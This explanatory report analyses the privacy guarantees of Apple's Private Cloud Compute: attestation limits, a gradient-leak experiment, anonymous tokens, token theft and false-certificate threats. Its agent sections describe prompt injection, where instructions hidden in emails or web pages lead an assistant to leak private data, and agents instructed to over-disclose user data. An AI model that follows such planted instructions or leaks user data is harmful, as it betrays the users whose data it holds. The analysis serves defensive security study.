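| A remote attack that runs any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that obtains request data or sensitive information about requests outside PCC's protected boundary | $250,000 |
| Access to request data or other sensitive user information from a privileged network position | $150,000 |
| Running unattested code from a privileged network position | $100,000 |
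| Accidental or unexpected data disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration problem | $50,000 |

The $100,000 category, running unattested code, concerns the software check most directly. The signed statement doesn't cover such code, so a device would accept the node without detecting the code. Apple will also consider serious flaws that fit none of these categories.

The VRE offers only virtual copies of a node. For PCC on Google Cloud, Apple has promised research tools and, through the bounty programme, access to live nodes in a research mode.

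## What a software check does not show about the software's behaviour

When a device accepts a PCC node, it has good evidence that the node runs a specific program from the public log. The check doesn't show whether that program keeps users' data or passes it on, which is what users care about.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz described this gap in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), twenty years before PCC. In their example, a remote computer proves that it is running Outlook 5.1. The other party wants to know whether the program obeys a security policy, but learns only which program is running. It then trusts the program to behave well, essentially because the vendor promises that it will. A program with a bug or a malicious function can pass the same check.

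They proposed attesting to the program's behaviour directly. A trusted virtual machine, meaning a layer of software that runs a program and controls its actions, could check that the program cannot open arbitrary network connections, then sign a statement confirming this. The program would have to be in a portable format such as Java's, because ordinary machine code has lost much of the structure the analysis needs. PCC runs ordinary machine code, and Apple's devices check its hash.

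Cryptography cannot guarantee deletion either, because, as Dittmar and colleagues explain, no protocol can force a node to forget a request.

To get from "this exact program is running" to "this program does not keep or leak data", a user therefore needs three more premises:

1. Apple publishes the binary that matches the logged measurement.
2. Someone competent examines it.
3. The examination would reveal a leak if there were one.

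### Two servers that passed the same check

Husain and Nguyen built a case in which the check succeeds and the server still keeps the data. They based it on Apple Reference Image, a feature Apple introduced in September 2026 to prove that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. The camera sensor signs the raw pixels, and the phone sends them to PCC, which verifies the signatures and turns the pixels into an ordinary JPEG. PCC has to decrypt the photograph to do this. Signed raw images with precise camera data would be useful for training image models, so a user has some reason to ask whether the server uses them for training.

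The researchers ran two small servers on a local machine. Each received a photograph, resized it, and returned a JPEG. A client program checked the signature on each server's measurement and looked for the measurement in a signed log, much as an Apple device does. The researchers had entered both measurements in the log. One server kept nothing, while the other computed and stored a gradient in the background.

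A training program uses gradients to work out how to adjust a model's weights. A gradient can also amount to a copy of the training example. In the test, each neuron in the first layer of a small network computed

z = w · x + b

Here x is the list of pixel values, w is the neuron's list of weights, and b is a constant called the bias. If ℓ is the model's error, the gradient consists of these two parts:

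∂ℓ/∂w = (∂ℓ/∂z) x

∂ℓ/∂b = ∂ℓ/∂z

The first part is the list of pixel values multiplied by a single number, and the second part is that number. Dividing the first by the second gives back the pixel values, unless the number is zero. The server shrank each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and stored the gradient of one neuron. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 12,288 numbers, or about 48 KB at four bytes each.

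Both servers passed the check for all 27 photographs and returned identical files. From the stored gradients, the researchers rebuilt every 64 by 64 image with no error beyond rounding. As a control, they removed the second server's measurement from the log, and the client rejected that server. The hidden work added at most 2.1 milliseconds to the median response time. A client with very precise timing might notice the delay, but normal variation in an internet connection would probably hide it.

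The experiment modelled PCC without using Apple's servers or the VRE, and it is not evidence that Apple trains on anyone's photographs. Exact reconstruction depends on favourable conditions, including a gradient computed from a single photograph and a suitable first layer in the network.

The result follows almost directly from the acceptance rule, which requires only that a valid measurement be in the log. The experiment mainly adds that the output doesn't reveal the leak to users either. It doesn't test whether an inspector would have found the leak, because nobody looked for it. Anyone who opened the second program would have seen code that computes a gradient and writes it to disk.

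### Who examines the published software

The first premise is the strongest, because Apple has committed to publishing every production binary and researchers can match each one to its log entry, though possibly only after it has been in use for 90 days.

Users can't examine the software themselves. In *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (2023), Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft point out that cloud services often change weekly, sometimes in a hurry to fix a security flaw. If every user waited for a review before accepting an update, the flaw would stay open. They expect only a limited number of organisations to carry out audits, but one audit can protect every user because all users rely on the same log.

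Little outside research on PCC has been published. Dittmar and colleagues knew of no earlier in-depth research on it except Apple's own, and their analysis of binaries concentrated on the user's device. Selmanaj's discovery of the darwin-init flaw shows that outsiders do examine the server software and find serious mistakes. But a user cannot tell from the log whether anyone has examined the release answering their request.

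Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues reply that the possibility of an audit already deters misconduct. A provider might disguise a spying version of the service as a security update, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, but the log would still contain signed evidence of who approved it, which an auditor could later examine.

This reply means the argument needs only a weaker second premise. A company with a reputation to lose may behave well if it merely suspects that someone will check. But an attacker who has stolen Apple's signing keys has less reason to worry about being checked, and a later audit cannot recover leaked data.

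### What makes a leak hard to find

An inspector can miss a leak even with readable source code. Researchers still find critical flaws in widely used software many years after its release, and a deliberate leak can look like an ordinary bug. With PCC, the inspector also lacks reproducible builds and symbols.

Suppose an inspector reads Apple's published source code for part of a node and finds nothing wrong. With a reproducible build, she could compile the code and compare its hash with that of the published binary. If the hashes matched, her conclusion would apply to the software on the servers.

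Without a reproducible build, a researcher who compiles Apple's published source will probably get a binary that differs from Apple's even if Apple is honest, because the compiler may have recorded a different time or file path. She cannot easily distinguish these harmless differences from an extra function that copies prompts. She therefore has to analyse Apple's binary and can use the source only as a guide. Reproducible builds would help only with the components whose source Apple has released, and she would still have to work out what the code does.

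An attested build could similarly link source code to a binary, without requiring every compiler to produce identical results. The build runs inside a TEE, which signs a statement that a particular source produced a particular binary. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues tried this with several open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL, and had to change only a few lines of the build instructions. For code that is not public, they suggest that someone other than the software provider hold the material for an audit.

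Missing symbols mainly slow the inspector down, leaving her less time for the suspicious parts of the software. With symbols, she might see that a function called "handleRequest" calls "deleteRequest", but without them she sees two numbered addresses and has to infer each function's purpose from its instructions. Symbols would give her little protection against deliberate deception, because a dishonest developer could choose misleading names.

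Dittmar and colleagues found a case in which the running service did not behave as its published source code suggests. An Apple device sends each request with a long-lived token that shows the device is allowed to use PCC, and the nodes' source code includes a check of the token's signature. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, Apple's production servers still answered. The servers did reject tokens with certain other changes, so the software apparently contains the signature check but does not use it. This doesn't give an attacker access, because each request also needs a valid single-use token. Apple acknowledged the researchers' reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the checks.

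A reproducible build might not have exposed this discrepancy, because the source and the binary could match even if a configuration setting turned the check off. The researchers found it by sending altered requests to live servers. That method can test whether a server rejects requests it should reject, but it cannot reveal whether the server secretly keeps a copy of a valid request.

An inspector who runs a release in the VRE learns only how it behaves with the inputs she tries. Code triggered by a certain date or phrase could remain inactive throughout her tests. Husain and Nguyen add that a model's weights can produce complicated, input-dependent behaviour without any visible branch in the code. Apple also built its own software for running models, and Trail of Bits expected this to make outside audits significantly more complex.

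### How the node's restrictions narrow the search

A hidden gradient is useful only if it leaves the node. The second server in the experiment could write to a disk that its owner could read later. A PCC node discards its disk keys at every restart, and Apple's monitoring system exports only logs and metrics specified in advance. A rogue program on a node would have to get the gradient out through one of the few permitted routes before the restart.

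This makes the third premise more plausible for PCC than for an arbitrary server with a published binary. An inspector can start with the routes by which data can leave the node, checking which programs may open network connections, what they send, and which fields the log filter lets through. Tracing these routes is still hard, but it takes much less work than understanding every operation the node performs on a photograph.

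The restrictions are part of the same software, so Apple could loosen them in a later release, and an inspector would have to notice the change. Some data also leaves PCC legitimately. Husain and Nguyen report that, under Apple's privacy notice for Reference Image, PCC sends Apple sensor identifiers and selected information about each photograph. Apple may keep some of these records after the user turns the feature off. A 48 KB gradient would stand out among them, but a program designed to leak data could hide a few bits in each of many records.

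Husain and Nguyen want Apple to forbid the photo program from computing gradients or keeping any other data derived from the image that it doesn't need. They also want Apple to disable the program's permanent storage and outgoing connections by default, and to publish a full list of what enters PCC, what leaves it and what it retains. Inspectors could check much of this by examining the program's permissions, which is easier than proving that a program never learns from its input.

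PCC's privacy promise would also change if Apple used the system for training. A model's weights retain information about its training data, so Trail of Bits concluded in 2024 that training would probably be incompatible with stateless computation. Apple's introductory post described only using trained models.

### Agents that have to send data out

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as web search or messaging, sends out some user data as part of its normal operation, whereas someone searching for a hidden leak treats outgoing user data as a fault. In June 2026, the day after Apple announced its new version of Siri, Matthew Green argued on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that such an agent can disclose private data even if private inference works perfectly.

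In Green's example, an agent arranges a business dinner for six. It reads the user's messages and learns when the guests are free and that one of them, Mike, has a severe allergy to Szechuan pepper. The same messages reveal that Mike is having an affair. The agent then searches for a suitable restaurant, books a table and sends the invitations.

If the agent could only run the model, the data would be safe, but the agent could do little more than summarise messages or draft replies. To find a restaurant, it has to query a search engine or another AI model, and each query reveals something about the guests. An efficient agent might send a more powerful outside model a list of thirty facts and ask for a restaurant that suits everyone. Even if PCC protected the agent's calculations completely, the outside service would still receive the list. What the list contains depends on the agent's judgement,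 which depends on how its developer trained and instructed it.

Green thinks PCC is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from reading the data during inference. He worries that the same agent could serve the user, an advertising business or a government, depending mainly on its instructions and perhaps some extra training. The company that writes the instructions may also run the search engine, and would then profit from detailed queries.

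This argument undermines the third premise, and better tools for reading binaries would not fix the problem. An inspector might examine all the code and find only a legitimate search function. An instruction to include relevant background in every query could look like an attempt to improve the results. To find out how much the agent discloses, she would have to run it on many realistic tasks with Apple's production model, whose weights outsiders cannot download.

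The software check may not cover the instructions. If they are in a measured file, Apple has to log a new release to change them. If they come from the user's device or from a setting Apple can change while a node runs, they could change without changing the node's measurement.

### What Apple's agents can reach

Green's argument shows what an agent could do, but it is not evidence that Siri discloses too much. A commenter on the post disputed its description of Apple's system, saying that the user's device coordinates the requests, that general knowledge comes from an index Apple maintains, and that agents on the device and in the cloud cannot reach the public internet. The commenter had kept no links to sources and was unsure how such an agent could book a table, but suggested that it might work through apps on the phone.

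Other accounts support part of this. In its announcement of the new Siri, Apple (2026) describes a "system orchestrator" that uses a search index and a set of app tools, both working entirely on the device. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* adds that the orchestrator combines the user's indexed data and on-screen content with tools that act inside apps. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second go* reports that Apple uses its own World Knowledge Service rather than Google Search.

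But according to Apple's privacy notice for Apple Intelligence, the system can use Search to "go out to the web" for current information, such as when someone asks Siri about the news. The commenter may still be right that the model never opens a web page itself, since an Apple service could open it instead. Either way, the model sends out a query based on the user's request.

If the query goes to Apple's service, Apple might learn something from it, even though Google may not. PCC is supposed to keep user data from Apple in particular, so Green's problem remains under the commenter's account.

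Apple does have a technical answer for some lookups: private information retrieval, which appears in the contents list that ConductAtlas reproduces. In one common form of this technique, the requester encrypts a one for the wanted record and a zero for every other record. To get the third of four records, d₁ to d₄, it sends Enc(0), Enc(0), Enc(1) and Enc(0), where Enc means "encrypted". The server cannot tell these apart. It multiplies each record by the matching number and adds the results:

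d₁ · Enc(0) + d₂ · Enc(0) + d₃ · Enc(1) + d₄ · Enc(0) = Enc(d₃)

The requester decrypts the result to get the third record. PCC's Visual Lookup feature, which identifies things in pictures, uses private information retrieval to protect its searches. The technique suits lookups in a prepared database, but it cannot hide a restaurant booking from the restaurant, which has to read the name and time.

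The same contents list includes an appendix on a "tool gateway protocol", which covers message formats and how connections begin and end. When PCC's agent calls tools on other PCC nodes, the data can stay within PCC's protection, but a tool that acts in an app or contacts an outside service may pass the data to someone with different rules. Apple warned in its *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session for developers, that PCC's guarantees do not carry over when an app sends data to another company's model.

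### Instructions hidden in messages

An agent can also disclose data because a stranger tells it to. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Green uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Siri needs all three to plan the dinner. The attacker doesn't have to break into a node or change its software, so every measurement still matches the log.

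Apple told developers that it treats untrusted content as data rather than instructions and limits what the model may do. The first defence depends on the model telling the two apart, and Green notes that even leading models still often fail to do so. The second can be stronger if ordinary code enforces it. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with a "lockdown mode" that restricts ChatGPT's web searches, because an attacker might use them to extract sensitive documents. An inspector can verify such a limit in the code, but each limit also removes something the agent could have done for its user.

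## How requests are kept from being steered to a compromised server

Apple assumes that a highly skilled attacker could take over a small number of PCC nodes despite their protections, for example by exploiting an unknown software bug or physically tampering with the machines. The attacker could then read every request those nodes decrypt. Apple's non-targetability requirement means that the attacker still cannot steer a chosen person's requests to those nodes without a broad attack on PCC.

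A request is confidential if only the user can read it, and anonymous if nobody can tell whose it is. Suppose a journalist called Clara asks PCC to summarise an email that begins "Dear Clara". If her request happens to reach a compromised node, the attacker can read the email and learn that it is hers. Non-targetability still holds, because the attacker could not steer her request to that node.

An anonymous service can still let an attacker target a particular user. If the service gave each user a permanent random number, its servers would not know users' names, but an attacker who learned someone's number could send all of that person's requests to one compromised server.

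Trail of Bits pointed out that non-targetability also reduces the harm from hardware that leaks data. To achieve non-targetability, Apple keeps information about the user away from the machines that choose a node, a method it calls target diffusion.

### The path of a request

PCC is free for users but expensive to run, so Apple has to check that each request comes from an eligible device and limit how many that device sends. An ordinary login would do both but would identify the user. Apple uses two kinds of anonymous token instead. Dittmar and colleagues describe the process, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, add details from decrypted network traffic and Apple's programs:

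1. The device proves to Apple's identity service that it may use PCC. The service signs a long-lived token for this user and device without seeing the token itself.
2. The device sends the long-lived token to a separate token-granting service, which signs a batch of one-time tokens, again without seeing them. The device tries to keep about 50 in reserve.
3. A load balancer offers the device a small selection of nodes that are likely to be free.
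4. The device checks these nodes' software and encrypts the request only to the ones that pass. The long-lived token is inside the encrypted request.
5. The device attaches a one-time token outside the encrypted part and sends everything off.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token and forwards the request to a node, which decrypts and answers it.

From the second step on, all traffic passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's IP address from Apple.

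In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one-time tokens expired after about 12 hours and long-lived tokens after several days. A device that presents the same long-lived token for days is recognisable, even if nobody knows its owner. The researchers suspect that Apple added the one-time tokens for this reason. The token-granting service can count the one-time tokens a device collects, but the gateway receives a different token with every request.

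If everything works as designed, the parties receive the following information:

| Party | What it receives | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | The device's identity and IP address, a disguised token | The finished token, all requests |
| Relay | The IP address, the size and timing of encrypted messages | The content of the messages |
| Token-granting service | The long-lived token, disguised one-time tokens | The user, the IP address, the finished one-time tokens |
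| Gateway and load balancer | A one-time token, the type of model needed, the encrypted request | The user, the IP address, the long-lived token, the prompt |
| PCC node | The prompt and the tokens | The IP address, and the user's name unless the prompt contains it |

### How a service signs a token without seeing it

The device uses a blind signature, which keeps the signing service from learning anything about the message it signs. The device also learns nothing about the service's private key. The cryptographer David Chaum invented the technique for untraceable payments, and *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies the RSA version.

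An RSA key consists of three numbers: n and e, which are public, and d, which only the service knows. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number, as long as each result is reduced "mod n", meaning replaced by its remainder after division by n.

Let t be a number that represents the token. The device picks a random number r and uses it to disguise t:

b = t · rᵉ mod n

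The service receives b and signs it with its private key:

s′ = bᵈ mod n = tᵈ · r mod n

The second form follows because (rᵉ)ᵈ gives back r. The device then divides by r, which only it knows:

s = s′ / r mod n = tᵈ mod n

This is an ordinary signature on t, although the service never received t. Anyone can verify it by checking that sᵉ mod n equals t.

As an example with small numbers, let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the token is t = 5 and the device picks r = 2. The device computes 5 · 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33, and sends 7 to the service. The service returns 7⁷ mod 33 = 28. The device divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature by computing 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the token, when divided by 33.

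When the token 5 turns up later with the signature 14, the service's records contain only the numbers 7 and 28, which could equally belong to another token. With t = 10 and r = 16, for example, the device would also have sent 7. For any token, some value of r would have produced the same 7, so the service cannot work out which token it signed, however much computing power it has. In practice, keys are hundreds of digits long, and the device first encodes the token in a standard format.

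The mathematics hides a token only among the other tokens signed with the same key, so it gives little protection if hardly anyone else is using the service. Timing can also suggest whose token it is, for instance if the identity service signs a token for Clara and a new token reaches the token-granting service a second later.

### What the relay hides and what it can reveal

Even if her tokens revealed nothing about her, Clara's IP address could identify her. PCC therefore uses a variant of Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard that Thomson and Wood describe in *Oblivious HTTP*. The device encrypts its message to the gateway's public key and sends it to the relay. The relay forwards the message from its own address, so the gateway can't see Clara's address when it decrypts the message. The reply returns the same way. PCC encrypts the prompt in an additional inner layer so that the gateway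 can read the one-time token but not the prompt.

Apple's relays belong to two other companies, Cloudflare and Fastly. According to Apple, an attacker would have to compromise both the relay and Apple's load balancer to steer requests by IP address. They would also need a compromised node to read those requests. *OpenPcc* notes that even without steering requests, someone who controls both the relay and a node can link a prompt to an IP address, but only for requests that reach that node.

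The relay companies could also cooperate with Apple voluntarily. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post about systems like PCC, warns that Apple and the relay companies could together identify a user and route that person's requests to a compromised node. The blind signatures would not prevent this, because the relay can recognise Clara by her address and tell the load balancer which message is hers. Non-targetability against Apple therefore depends partly on the independence of two other companies.

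Thomson and Wood describe several ways a relay can fail without openly cooperating. An observer on both sides of it could match messages by time and size. A busy relay makes this harder because there are more messages to match, and devices can pad messages to disguise their length. The relay could also delay messages to make matching harder, but users would wait longer for answers. If the relay blocks devices that send too many requests, the gateway learns that the remaining traffic comes from devices that didn't, which slightly narrows the group of possible senders.

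A more direct attack is for the gateway to give Clara a public key that nobody else has. It could then recognise every message encrypted with that key, whatever address it came from. According to the forum post, Trail of Bits found this weakness in Meta's comparable service, and Apple deals with it by publishing its relay keys in the transparency log.

The keys that sign tokens need similar protection. Blind signing hides the token from the signer, but each token identifies the key that signed it. A dishonest identity service could use a separate key for Clara alone. The token-granting service would then recognise her long-lived token and could sign her one-time tokens with another key reserved for her. The load balancer could recognise those tokens and offer her only compromised nodes. Nobody has reported such an attack on PCC, and it would require several of Apple's services to work together.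 A device could prevent it by accepting only signing keys that it knows other devices also receive.

### The chance of reaching a compromised node

Target diffusion makes it a matter of luck whether a request reaches a compromised node. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe Apple's real system. Suppose PCC has 10,000 nodes, an attacker controls 10 of them, and each request goes to one node at random. The chance that a single request is processed on a bad node is

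10 / 10,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If Clara sends 20 requests a day, she sends 600 in a month. The chance that all of them avoid the bad nodes is 0.999 multiplied by itself 600 times, so the chance that at least one does not is

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45, or 45%

The risk is tiny for one request but substantial for a regular user. However, the attacker can't single out Clara, because everyone who sends 600 requests has the same 45% risk, and raising hers would raise it for all of them. The attacker also can't choose which of her requests to read. On average, the bad nodes would receive 0.6 of her 600 requests, and a request they received might be unimportant, such as a shopping list. To have an even chance of reading one particular request, the attacker would need to control 5,000 nodes.

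Non-targetability gives much less protection against an attacker who doesn't care whose data they get. Someone looking for bank details could search everything the ten nodes received, or 0.1% of all requests. An attacker interested in Clara could search the same material for her name. According to the forum post, non-targetability limits the effect of a compromised node but does not help the users who happen to be routed to it.

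The real odds depend partly on how many nodes run the model a request needs, which this calculation leaves out. If there were 500 such nodes and all ten compromised nodes were among them, the risk per request would be 2% rather than 0.1%. Apple sends the most demanding tasks to Google Cloud, so PCC has at least two separate pools of hardware, and the size of each pool affects the risk.

If PCC's multi-turn agent kept each conversation on one node, Clara's 600 messages might form only 60 conversations. Her chance of reaching a bad node at least once would fall to about 6%, but if she did reach one, the attacker would get a whole conversation instead of one message.

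The device also encrypts each request to several nodes, although only one has to answer. If the load balancer offers ten, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 1%, ten times the chance that a compromised node processes the request. The difference matters only if the attacker can also copy encrypted traffic inside the data centre and pass it to the compromised nodes. Such an attacker would have a better than 99% chance of reading at least one of Clara's 600 requests, and the same chance with every other user who sent that many. The attack would therefore be broad and involve copying a great deal of traffic. The risk would be far greater if the device encrypted each request to all 10,000 nodes.

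The load balancer favors nodes that are likely to be free, so its choice isn't completely random. A compromised node might attract extra requests by falsely appearing idle. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could put compromised nodes on every list it returns.

Apple calls the selection "statistically auditable". If researchers collected the lists that many devices received, a node that appeared far too often would stand out. This should work well against an attacker who favours a compromised node for everyone. It would work less well if the relay helped to single out Clara, because only her lists would be unusual and they would hardly affect the overall statistics. To detect that, someone would have to examine the records on her device.

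### Weaknesses in the tokens

Dittmar and colleagues tested how strictly Apple handles its tokens by extracting them from a Mac, changing or swapping them, and checking whether PCC still answered. Apple's servers rejected expired one-time tokens, but the results of other tests were less reassuring.

The most important finding for privacy concerns a value called a salt. In the standard that Apple's tokens follow, each token contains a random number called a nonce. In Apple's one-time tokens, the nonce is a hash calculated with SHA-256, a common hash function:

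nonce = SHA-256(long-lived token ‖ salt)

The device stores a different salt with each one-time token. Anyone who has the salt and both tokens can repeat the calculation and confirm that the tokens belong together. The nonce looks random to everyone else. According to Dittmar and colleagues, only the node that processes the request receives all three.

Every request contains the long-lived token, so a compromised node could tell which of the requests it received came from the same device, even without the salt. The salt also links the request to the one-time token that the gateway checked. If one request contained Clara's name, the attacker could link her name to any other requests from her device that the compromised nodes had received during the several days her long-lived token was valid.

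This weakens anonymity but does not let the attacker steer Clara's requests. The load balancer receives neither the salt nor the long-lived token, so it still cannot recognise her next request. The node does not receive her IP address. Most of her requests would still go to uncompromised nodes.

Apple's source code uses the salt to check that a one-time token came from a particular long-lived token, and Apple's documentation described this check. But when the researchers combined tokens from two different Macs, PCC accepted every combination. The salt linked the tokens even though Apple's servers were not enforcing the check that required it.

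The researchers also found that one-time tokens worked more than once. They restored a used token from a backup and sent it again, and PCC accepted the same token for two to five requests before refusing it. They restarted the Mac to rule out an open connection as the cause. To prevent all reuse, the gateway has to keep a record of every used token until that token expires. Several gateways that share their records with a short delay would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

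Reusing tokens mainly harms Apple, because a user can get a few extra answers from each one, but it could also have a minor effect on privacy. Thomson and Wood warn that a relay can copy and resend an encrypted request, and they leave it to the server to reject the copies. If a token works five times, some copies may be accepted, giving a compromised node another chance to receive the request. The relay still could not read the request, and an honest device does not reuse its tokens.

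The missing signature check on long-lived tokens, described in the previous section, threatens neither confidentiality nor non-targetability. Apple put the long-lived token in the request so that it could block abusive users later, and someone with a forged token might escape such a block. Zhou and colleagues found a likely explanation in Apple's source code. The node checks the signature, but it rejects a request that fails the check only if a certain setting is on, and that setting is off by default. Some other check was probably still active, since PCC did reject tokens with a wrong key identifier.

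A single device could also obtain six long-lived tokens in a row before Apple's limits stopped it. This multiplies the device's allowance but reveals nothing about other users.

Apple responded to all these findings, as it had to the missing signature check, by changing only its documentation. Dittmar and colleagues concluded in a conference talk on 30 June 2026 that some of PCC's design choices could still expose private information. The salt is the clearest example. The other findings show that Apple enforced its usage rules loosely, which wastes its computing time but does not give attackers access to prompts.

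### Stolen tokens

Zhou and colleagues showed that a thief could take the tokens from one Mac and use them on another, because Apple's tokens aren't tied to the device that requested them. In their scenario, the victim installs a malicious app and clicks "Allow" on the macOS prompt to let it read a stored password item. The app, which doesn't need administrator rights, then sends the tokens to the thief.

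To test this, the researchers used up one Mac's allowance with very large prompts, then requested new tokens until the identity service refused to issue any more. After they added tokens from a second Mac, the first Mac could use PCC again and could fetch new one-time tokens. In another test, they used up the second Mac's allowance from the first Mac. The second Mac then showed only a message that Apple Intelligence was currently unavailable, which most people would take for an ordinary service failure.

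A long-lived token lasted several days and the allowance renewed after about a day, so a thief could use up the allowance repeatedly. The victim could not cancel the token. Apple would also struggle to trace the thief, because the relay hides the thief's address just as it hides an honest user's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that criminals could collect tokens from many Macs and resell access to Apple's models.

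The tokens do not decrypt anything, so the thief can't use them to read the victim's requests. They could weaken non-targetability in one situation the researchers did not test. The load balancer receives a one-time token with each request, so an attacker who had copied Clara's unused tokens and also controlled the load balancer could recognise her requests and steer them to a compromised node. But an attacker with a malicious app on Clara's Mac would usually have easier ways to get at her data.

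Apple confirmed the attack, paid a bounty and changed where macOS 26.2 stores the tokens, so that normally only programs with a special permission from Apple can read them. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-43509, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device*. The change makes the tokens harder to steal, but a stolen token would still work on another device.

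Zhou and colleagues argue that a full solution has to bind each token cryptographically to its rightful user. This is difficult to combine with target diffusion, because a proof that a token belongs to a user's Mac must not let anyone identify that Mac. To limit the damage more simply, Apple could replace its signing keys every few hours so that stolen tokens expire sooner, or have the Secure Enclave encrypt the tokens on the device. The researchers reported that the macOS 26.2 change could still be bypassed, and Apple confirmed this and began work on further patches.

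## Who vouches for the hardware

Before a user's device trusts a PCC node, it needs a certificate from Apple proving that the node is a genuine PCC server. In the original system, Apple also designs the chip, writes and approves the software, keeps the transparency log and runs the service, so users depend on one company for every part of the check.

When Apple released its research tools in October 2024, a commenter writing as mike_hearn explained that the whole design could fail because there is no good way to prove that an attestation key originated inside a genuine chip. Users have to trust the company that certifies the key.

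Suppose Apple wanted to read requests without changing any published software. It could do this:

1. Apple creates a signing key on an ordinary computer that has no Secure Enclave.
2. Its certificate authority, the system that issues certificates, certifies the key as belonging to a genuine PCC node.
3. Apple copies the measurement of a harmless release from the public log.
4. It creates a pair of encryption keys, keeps the private one, and signs the public one together with the copied measurement.
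5. The load balancer offers this computer to users' devices.

The false node has a valid certificate, a valid signature and a logged measurement, so the device encrypts the request to it. The computer can then decrypt and save the request without ever running the harmless release.

A false node would be harder to discover than a rogue software release, because Apple must record each release's measurement in the log and publish a matching binary. Researchers could examine every published PCC binary and find no trace of a false node. Logging the hardware as well would not solve the problem, because Apple could log a key it had made outside the manufacturing process.

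In PCC, Apple has the signing keys, the servers and the traffic. The commenter contrasted this with conventional confidential computing, where one company makes the processor and another uses it. A cloud company that runs Intel processors cannot forge Intel's attestations because it doesn't have Intel's signing keys. Intel could forge them but has little reason to, since it doesn't run the service and has no user data to steal. Intel also doesn't know which processors a customer has and cannot intercept the customer's network connections.

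Nobody has presented evidence that Apple has certified a false node. But the device's check could not detect one, so any protection has to come from how Apple issues certificates.

### From the factory to the certificate

Apple's controls begin during manufacture. Apple said in 2024 that it inventories each node's components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. The imaging includes optical and X-ray scans of the circuit boards. Apple compares these with reference images, so an added chip should stand out. It later scans a sample of the nodes in service.

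When a server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources. An observer with no affiliation to Apple monitors the process. Apple did not name the observer in its post. The server receives its certificate only after these checks.

The scans and the tamper switch mainly protect real nodes from interference, for example by someone who intercepts a shipment and adds a spying device. Apple expects them to make a large-scale hardware attack extremely expensive and easy to discover. It accepts that a skilled attacker might still extract data from a few nodes, and relies on target diffusion to stop that attacker from choosing whose data they get.

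A false certificate is a different danger because it doesn't require a real node. Apple guards against it with its procedure for signing certificates, which it calls a ceremony. The certificate authority is offline, and its signing key is kept in hardware security modules, which can sign data without revealing the key. According to Apple's description in EY's 2026 report, each ceremony requires people from three separate Apple teams.

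A ceremony can cover thousands of nodes, so Apple wrote a toolkit that automates most of the steps. The participants first confirm that their version of the toolkit is approved. The toolkit then runs five checks on every node, and a node that fails any of them gets no certificate. Apple requires a documented chain of custody for the hardware, proof that the chip is authentic and untampered Apple silicon, and a configuration that meets its published policies.

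The toolkit also includes controls to confirm that the security modules have issued no certificates outside a ceremony, and these are the most relevant to the commenter's objection. To certify a false node, someone at Apple would have to get it past three teams during a ceremony, or use the security modules in secret and then defeat the controls. Either would be very difficult for a single dishonest employee. It could be easier for Apple's management, which directs all three teams and decides how the toolkit works.

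### What Ernst & Young examined

Apple hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to examine this process. The results appear in SOC 3 reports, a standard format for an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls. Every quarter, Apple issues a new report covering the previous 12 months.

EY's report on the period from 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025 is dated 4 February 2026, about six months after the period ended. The report on 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026 followed on 25 June 2026, eight weeks after its period ended. Together they cover 21 months without a gap.

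Both times, EY's opinion was that Apple's controls over the provisioning system, which prepares and certifies nodes, were effective throughout the period. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", an auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence.

EY studied Apple's policies and processes and tested whether the controls worked in practice. According to Apple, verifying the toolkit involves observing, inspecting and repeating the ceremony controls. To make this possible, the toolkit can run one check on one node and show all the data it requested and received. It can also list the web addresses it consulted, so that a person can repeat the check without the toolkit.

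Neither report lists the individual tests, the number of nodes EY sampled or any minor failures it found. Readers therefore learn that the controls passed, but cannot judge how hard EY tried to find a false certificate.

The auditing standard has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Apple chose security, processing integrity and confidentiality. Leaving out privacy matters less than it may appear to, because a node goes through provisioning before it receives any user data. Several other exclusions limit what the reports can show:

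- EY gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.
- It did not assess Apple's overall programme for managing cybersecurity risk.
- The examination did not cover users' devices or requests that go to ChatGPT.
- It did not cover the physical security that three other companies provide.

Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC operate buildings where Apple rents space for some of its servers. Apple expects them to control entry electronically, keep camera recordings for 90 days and review every quarter who has access. Apple reads their audit reports once a year. EY did not evaluate whether the companies had put these measures in place, so its opinion assumes that the measures work.

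EY also warns that controls may fail because of hardware flaws, a breakdown at a supplier, or persistent attackers with advanced technical means. Both reports are for Apple, members of its Security Research Device Program and its enterprise customers. Anyone else, including almost everyone whose requests PCC handles, may read them only after agreeing not to rely on them.

The reports are good evidence that Apple followed its own procedure in normal operation, and that carelessness or one corrupt employee would probably not produce a false certificate. They are weaker evidence about what Apple could do as a company. In October 2024 the commenter had already argued that an outside auditor works within a process Apple controls. The safeguards would stop Apple itself only if employees became whistleblowers or the auditor was willing and able to shut down Apple Intelligence. An iPhone would also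 accept a false certificate immediately, but EY would not report on that period until months later.

### Hardware from three other companies

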